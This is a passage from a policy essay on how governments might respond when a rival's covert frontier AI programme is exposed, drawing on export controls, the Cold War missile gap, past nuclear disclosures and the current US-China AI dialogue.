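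The same coalition would be harder to extend now. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. On a visit to Beijing in November 2026, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said that export controls were for his country to decide and that the United States should not pass a bill tightening limits on sales of chip-making equipment to China. Elbalad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*, which relays the South China Morning Post, reports his remarks and a joint Dutch and Chinese statement supporting continued dialogue on such controls. Berendsen was not responding to an accusation about a secret programme, and such an accusation might change his mind.

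Washington is also divided over selling American chips to China. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has favoured the sales, while Bessent is more hawkish. Trump said he wanted to sell only "older chips", and added that China would make its own if it couldn't buy them. An ally whose companies would lose sales might reasonably ask whether the Americans meant to keep their own rules.

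China could also impose economic costs on members of a coalition. It dominates the supply of several minerals that chip makers and arms manufacturers need. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November 2026, and that the wider trade truce runs only until 10 January. Beijing had just threatened countermeasures against new American chip curbs. Russia used its gas in much the same way in 2022, but China's economy is more than eight times the size of Russia's, and far more companies depend on it.

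Chip controls would also be a weaker threat against China than they once were. Many are already in force, whereas the sanctions Biden threatened against Putin were mostly new. TechRadar reports that the Commerce Department has begun restricting Chinese companies' access to advanced chips they rent in foreign data centres. Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can get under licence, because China is trying to build up its own supply. He thinks Chinese chip makers are many years behind. If he is right about that, the existing controls still slow a covert programme.

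A coalition would be even harder to build if the accused state were the United States. Most of the governments that might object buy their chips and cloud computing from American companies, and many rely on American troops. They might publicly demand an explanation, but they seem unlikely to impose sanctions. A smaller country would be much easier to pressure, provided the United States and China both wanted its programme stopped. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by those two could attract nearly every other state, using sanctions where incentives failed.

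### Why 2022 is a generous comparison

In 2022 Ukraine's supporters had a country to help. Its president asked foreign parliaments for weapons by video, and refugees arrived at supporters' borders. A covert AI programme might eventually harm billions of people, but it would have no identifiable victims when it was disclosed. Citizens would have to accept higher prices or lost jobs to prevent harm that might never happen. Before the invasion, Germans, Italians and French people were reluctant even to risk a recession for Ukraine.

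The allies had also drafted many of their sanctions during the winter, and they imposed them when Russia invaded. Governments could prepare for an AI disclosure in the same way, by writing chip rules and agreeing on what they would demand from an accused state. They would not first have to agree that anyone was cheating, just as allies who doubted the intelligence in late 2021 still helped to prepare sanctions. But an AI disclosure would bring no event like the invasion of 24 February to set a date for action. If the programme continued quietly, a finance ministry could always ask for another month to study the costs.

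Some governments that learned of a hidden frontier model might offer its owner money, chips or political support in return for access, whereas no NATO member could profit much from the invasion of Ukraine.

### Belief can also start a race

A government with its own AI companies could respond to the news by speeding them up. Whether it does so depends on how likely it thinks it is that the rival is racing, and on what it fears most. Let *p* be that probability. Let *b* be what the government gains by holding back when the rival is also holding back, such as more time to make AI safe. Let *a* be what it loses by holding back when the rival is racing. It does better to hold back only if:

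*p* < *b* / (*a* + *b*)

If a government fears falling behind as much as it values the extra time, it should switch to racing once *p* passes 50 per cent. If it fears falling behind three times as much, it should switch at 25 per cent. In the last section's invented example, a distrusted accuser raised a minister's belief to 25 per cent, and a trusted one raised it to 67 per cent. A more persuasive disclosure therefore gives a fearful government more reason to race.

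Disclosure alone leaves such a government to choose between racing and falling behind, so a coalition would have to offer it a third choice. Inspections could lower *p* if inspectors found nothing or the accused state stopped. Allies could lower *a* by promising to share their best models, or defences against the rival's models.

### The missile gap

The United States has raced before to catch up with a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, a secret report commissioned by President Dwight Eisenhower warned that the country could soon be vulnerable to Soviet long-range missiles. Its conclusions leaked to The Washington Post that December. In August 1958 an American intelligence estimate judged that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev,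 encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed. U-2 flights had found no sign of a large deployment, but they had covered only part of the country, and he would not answer his critics by revealing the flights. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and won. In March 1961 he asked Congress for more money to build Polaris missile submarines faster and to double the capacity for producing Minuteman, a new land-based missile. That September, after satellites had photographed much more of the Soviet Union, a new estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at between 10 and 25. The true figure was probably four, and the United States had several times as many.

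The correction was itself a strategic declassification. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, said publicly that American nuclear forces were far stronger than Soviet ones and that Soviet secrecy no longer hid this. His speech ended the argument about the missile gap but did not shrink the American missile programme, which went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who oversaw the deployment, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. Many historians also think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because Gilpatric's speech had exposed Soviet weakness.

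Fear of a missile gap was only one reason for the American build-up. The air force wanted many more missiles than it got, and Congress liked the contracts. The gap did not exist, whereas a disclosure about AI might be true. A leak did more than any authorised release to spread belief in the gap, and Eisenhower's silence made things worse. A careful release of what the U-2s had seen might have calmed the country. The danger with AI is that a government could reveal a rival's secret programme without being able to say how large it is. American estimates of Soviet missiles went wrong in the same way, because analysts knew that the Soviets could build hundreds but had to guess how many they had built.

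### How officials already use claims about China

American officials have spent two years citing Chinese progress as a reason for speed. When DeepSeek's R1 model startled investors in January 2025, Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. His administration's AI plan of July 2025 was titled *Winning the Race*. In a May 2025 interview, Vice-President JD Vance was unsure whether the government should ever pause AI development, because he worried that China would carry on and Americans would end up at the mercy of Chinese AI.

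The pattern continued in 2026. In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed a strategy stating that speed wins and that moving too slowly was now riskier than moving imperfectly, according to The Cipher Brief. The day after Trump met Xi in November, Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) also quotes Trump: "whoever wins SI wins".

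These officials were mostly talking about Chinese models that anyone can download. The Cipher Brief puts those models roughly three to seven months behind the best American ones, depending on who is measuring. Carlos Perez, an American security executive, told The Cipher Brief that China also has models it has not released, so the real gap "may be smaller or larger" than public comparisons suggest. A hidden programme would give officials who want speed a better argument, because nobody could say how far behind it was and they could cite only the possibility that the gap is smaller.

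It is hard to tell how much the claims about China have changed policy. Hegseth and Vance might have favoured speed anyway and found China a convenient reason. Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi in the same press conference in which he talked about winning, so fear of Chinese AI has not ruled out talks with China. But the guardrails have no content yet, while the Pentagon has had its strategy since January.

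### What the accused state could do

The accused government would almost certainly deny the charge. Denial is easy when nobody can check the building, and Beijing already has a response that covers nearly any American claim. *From dark money campaigns to official narratives*, an article in the state-run People's Daily, calls American warnings about Chinese AI "threat inflation" that serves industry and may hinder technical dialogue on risks. It builds on a Wired report that an American group linked to AI investors offered influencers about $5,000 a video to portray Chinese AI as a threat. The group was not a government agency, and its campaign is not evidence of what the intelligence agencies know, but a reader in Jakarta or Nairobi might not separate the campaign from an official disclosure.

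The exposed government could also hide its programme better. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger secret effort to enrich uranium, and inspectors uncovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. An exposed AI project could move to several smaller sites or into a mine, and its managers could cut the number of people who knew about it. Other governments would then know that the programme had once existed but would have less chance of tracking it.

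A third response is to publish the accuser's secrets. In September 2022 Chinese authorities accused the NSA of hacking a Chinese university that does military research, and gave technical details of the tools it had allegedly used. Against an accusation about AI, Beijing could start with what is already public. The Cipher Brief reports that Anthropic put frontier models on classified American networks under a $200 million contract signed in July 2025, and that the Pentagon later fell out with Anthropic because the company would not drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. China could ask what the Pentagon wanted to do that Anthropic had refused. That could persuade other governments that both powers were doing the same thing, even though it would not disprove the American charge.

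Finally, the accused state could walk out of talks. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and the same day China suspended a joint working group on cyber security that was about a year old. In September 2015, after the Obama administration signalled that it was preparing sanctions, Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain, and a new dialogue began that December. The public accusation interrupted talks for more than a year, but together with the threat of sanctions it probably helped produce an agreement that quiet diplomacy had not.

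The outcome was worse with North Korea. In October 2002 American officials confronted it in private about a secret uranium programme and then announced that it had admitted the charge, which it later denied. Washington and its partners stopped the oil shipments they had promised under a 1994 agreement. North Korea expelled the international inspectors in December, announced in January that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. The uranium programme was real, as North Korea showed an American scientist in 2010. But the quarrel also ended the monitoring of its plutonium, the material it already knew how to make. The disclosure was not the only cause of the collapse, because the American decision to stop the oil also contributed.

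### Disclosure as preparation for sabotage

A government that reads about its own secret data centre in a foreign newspaper may wonder whether an attack will follow. Some experts think governments should have this fear. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They argue that a state close to dominating AI would threaten its rivals so badly that they would sabotage its projects, and that fear of this should stop any state from trying.

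They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the great powers. The steps they describe start with spying and escalate to covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then open attacks on power supplies and cooling, and, as a last resort, bombing data centres. To limit escalation, they want governments to explain in advance what they would attack and why, put large data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of one another's sites to tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones.

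A disclosure could serve this strategy by showing the target that others know about the project, which the threat requires. It would also prepare the public for an attack and give the attacker a legal argument, however weak. A state that only wanted inspections would publish much the same information, so the accused government could not easily tell whether it was facing a demand for inspections or a threat of attack.

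A state that planned secret sabotage, though, would have good reason to keep quiet. The Stuxnet cyberattack, which destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009, worked partly because Iranian engineers thought their machines were faulty. If Washington publicly described a Chinese data centre and the servers there soon began to fail, Washington would be the obvious suspect. Publishing can therefore suggest that a government has chosen pressure over sabotage, and the government could make this clearer by proposing an inspection and a date for a reply in the same statement.

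The accused state might not find this reassuring. Israel bombed the Syrian building before anyone published the case against it, and the United States bombed Fordow almost sixteen years after Obama exposed it. A government that expected an attack would have reason to bury its chips and finish training first, and both would make the programme harder for outsiders to check. The threat also depends on telling a forbidden training run from other computing, which foreign agencies often couldn't do. If they guessed wrong, they could bomb a company that was serving customers.

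### The private alternative

Washington and Beijing now have a channel for raising such a matter privately. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The previous official round was in May 2024, under Biden. Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, notes the two-year gap in the essay *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026) and argues that talks cannot end the rivalry but could build technical confidence and keep the rivalry from causing a crisis.

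The first round took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. Later that month the two governments announced the regular dialogue and the channel for reporting incidents. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, gives 27 November as the date of the next round and says the two sides were preparing it through the same trade mechanism. As of late November, no public report of that round seems to have appeared.

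The agenda so far does not include hidden programmes. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and to have a direct line for warning each other of serious incidents. The aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", he said in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column by Gilad Abiri, suggests that they next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A secret military model might never be released, so such rules might not apply to it. The incident line has a similar gap, because a government reporting an accident in a secret project would have to admit that the project existed.

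The two governments also describe their understandings differently. Bessent spoke of human involvement in military decisions. In Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", which is broader and less precise. An American who wanted to accuse China of breaking an understanding would have trouble finding a version of it that both sides accept.

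Still, a private approach has advantages over a public one. The accused government could stop or open up the programme without appearing to give in. Voters and legislators in other countries would not demand a race. The source would be no safer, but other governments would learn nothing from the approach. The Soviet Union first shared its 1977 tip about South Africa's test site privately, although the pressure that followed was partly public.

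The main weakness of a private warning is that it brings no pressure from anyone else. Burns warned Putin privately by telephone from Moscow, and the invasion went ahead. If a government learns in private that others know about its data centre, it gains time to move the chips before inspectors ask to see them. If the accuser publishes later, its allies may also ask why it kept quiet. A deadline for an answer would limit the delay, though the accused state may treat it as a threat.

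The link to trade both helps and hurts the AI talks. They have continued despite recent tension. In early November a newspaper reported that American security services suspected a businesswoman close to Nvidia's chief executive of working for Chinese intelligence, which China's foreign ministry called "a smear". Washington then tightened its chip controls days before the summit, and Xi still welcomed Trump warmly in Shenzhen. But an accusation of hiding a frontier programme would be aimed at Xi's own government, in a forum run by the officials responsible for tariffs. Either side could suspend the AI talks to gain something on trade. It might be better to send an intelligence chief with the warning, as Biden sent Burns.

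Other countries have no seat in the US-China dialogue. If Japanese intelligence found a hidden Chinese data centre, Tokyo would have to ask Washington to raise it, and Washington might then drop the matter in return for a trade concession, such as soybean purchases. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that China has said it values the talks with the United States but wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. The UN has no inspectors for AI, so it could not yet examine what Tokyo had found.
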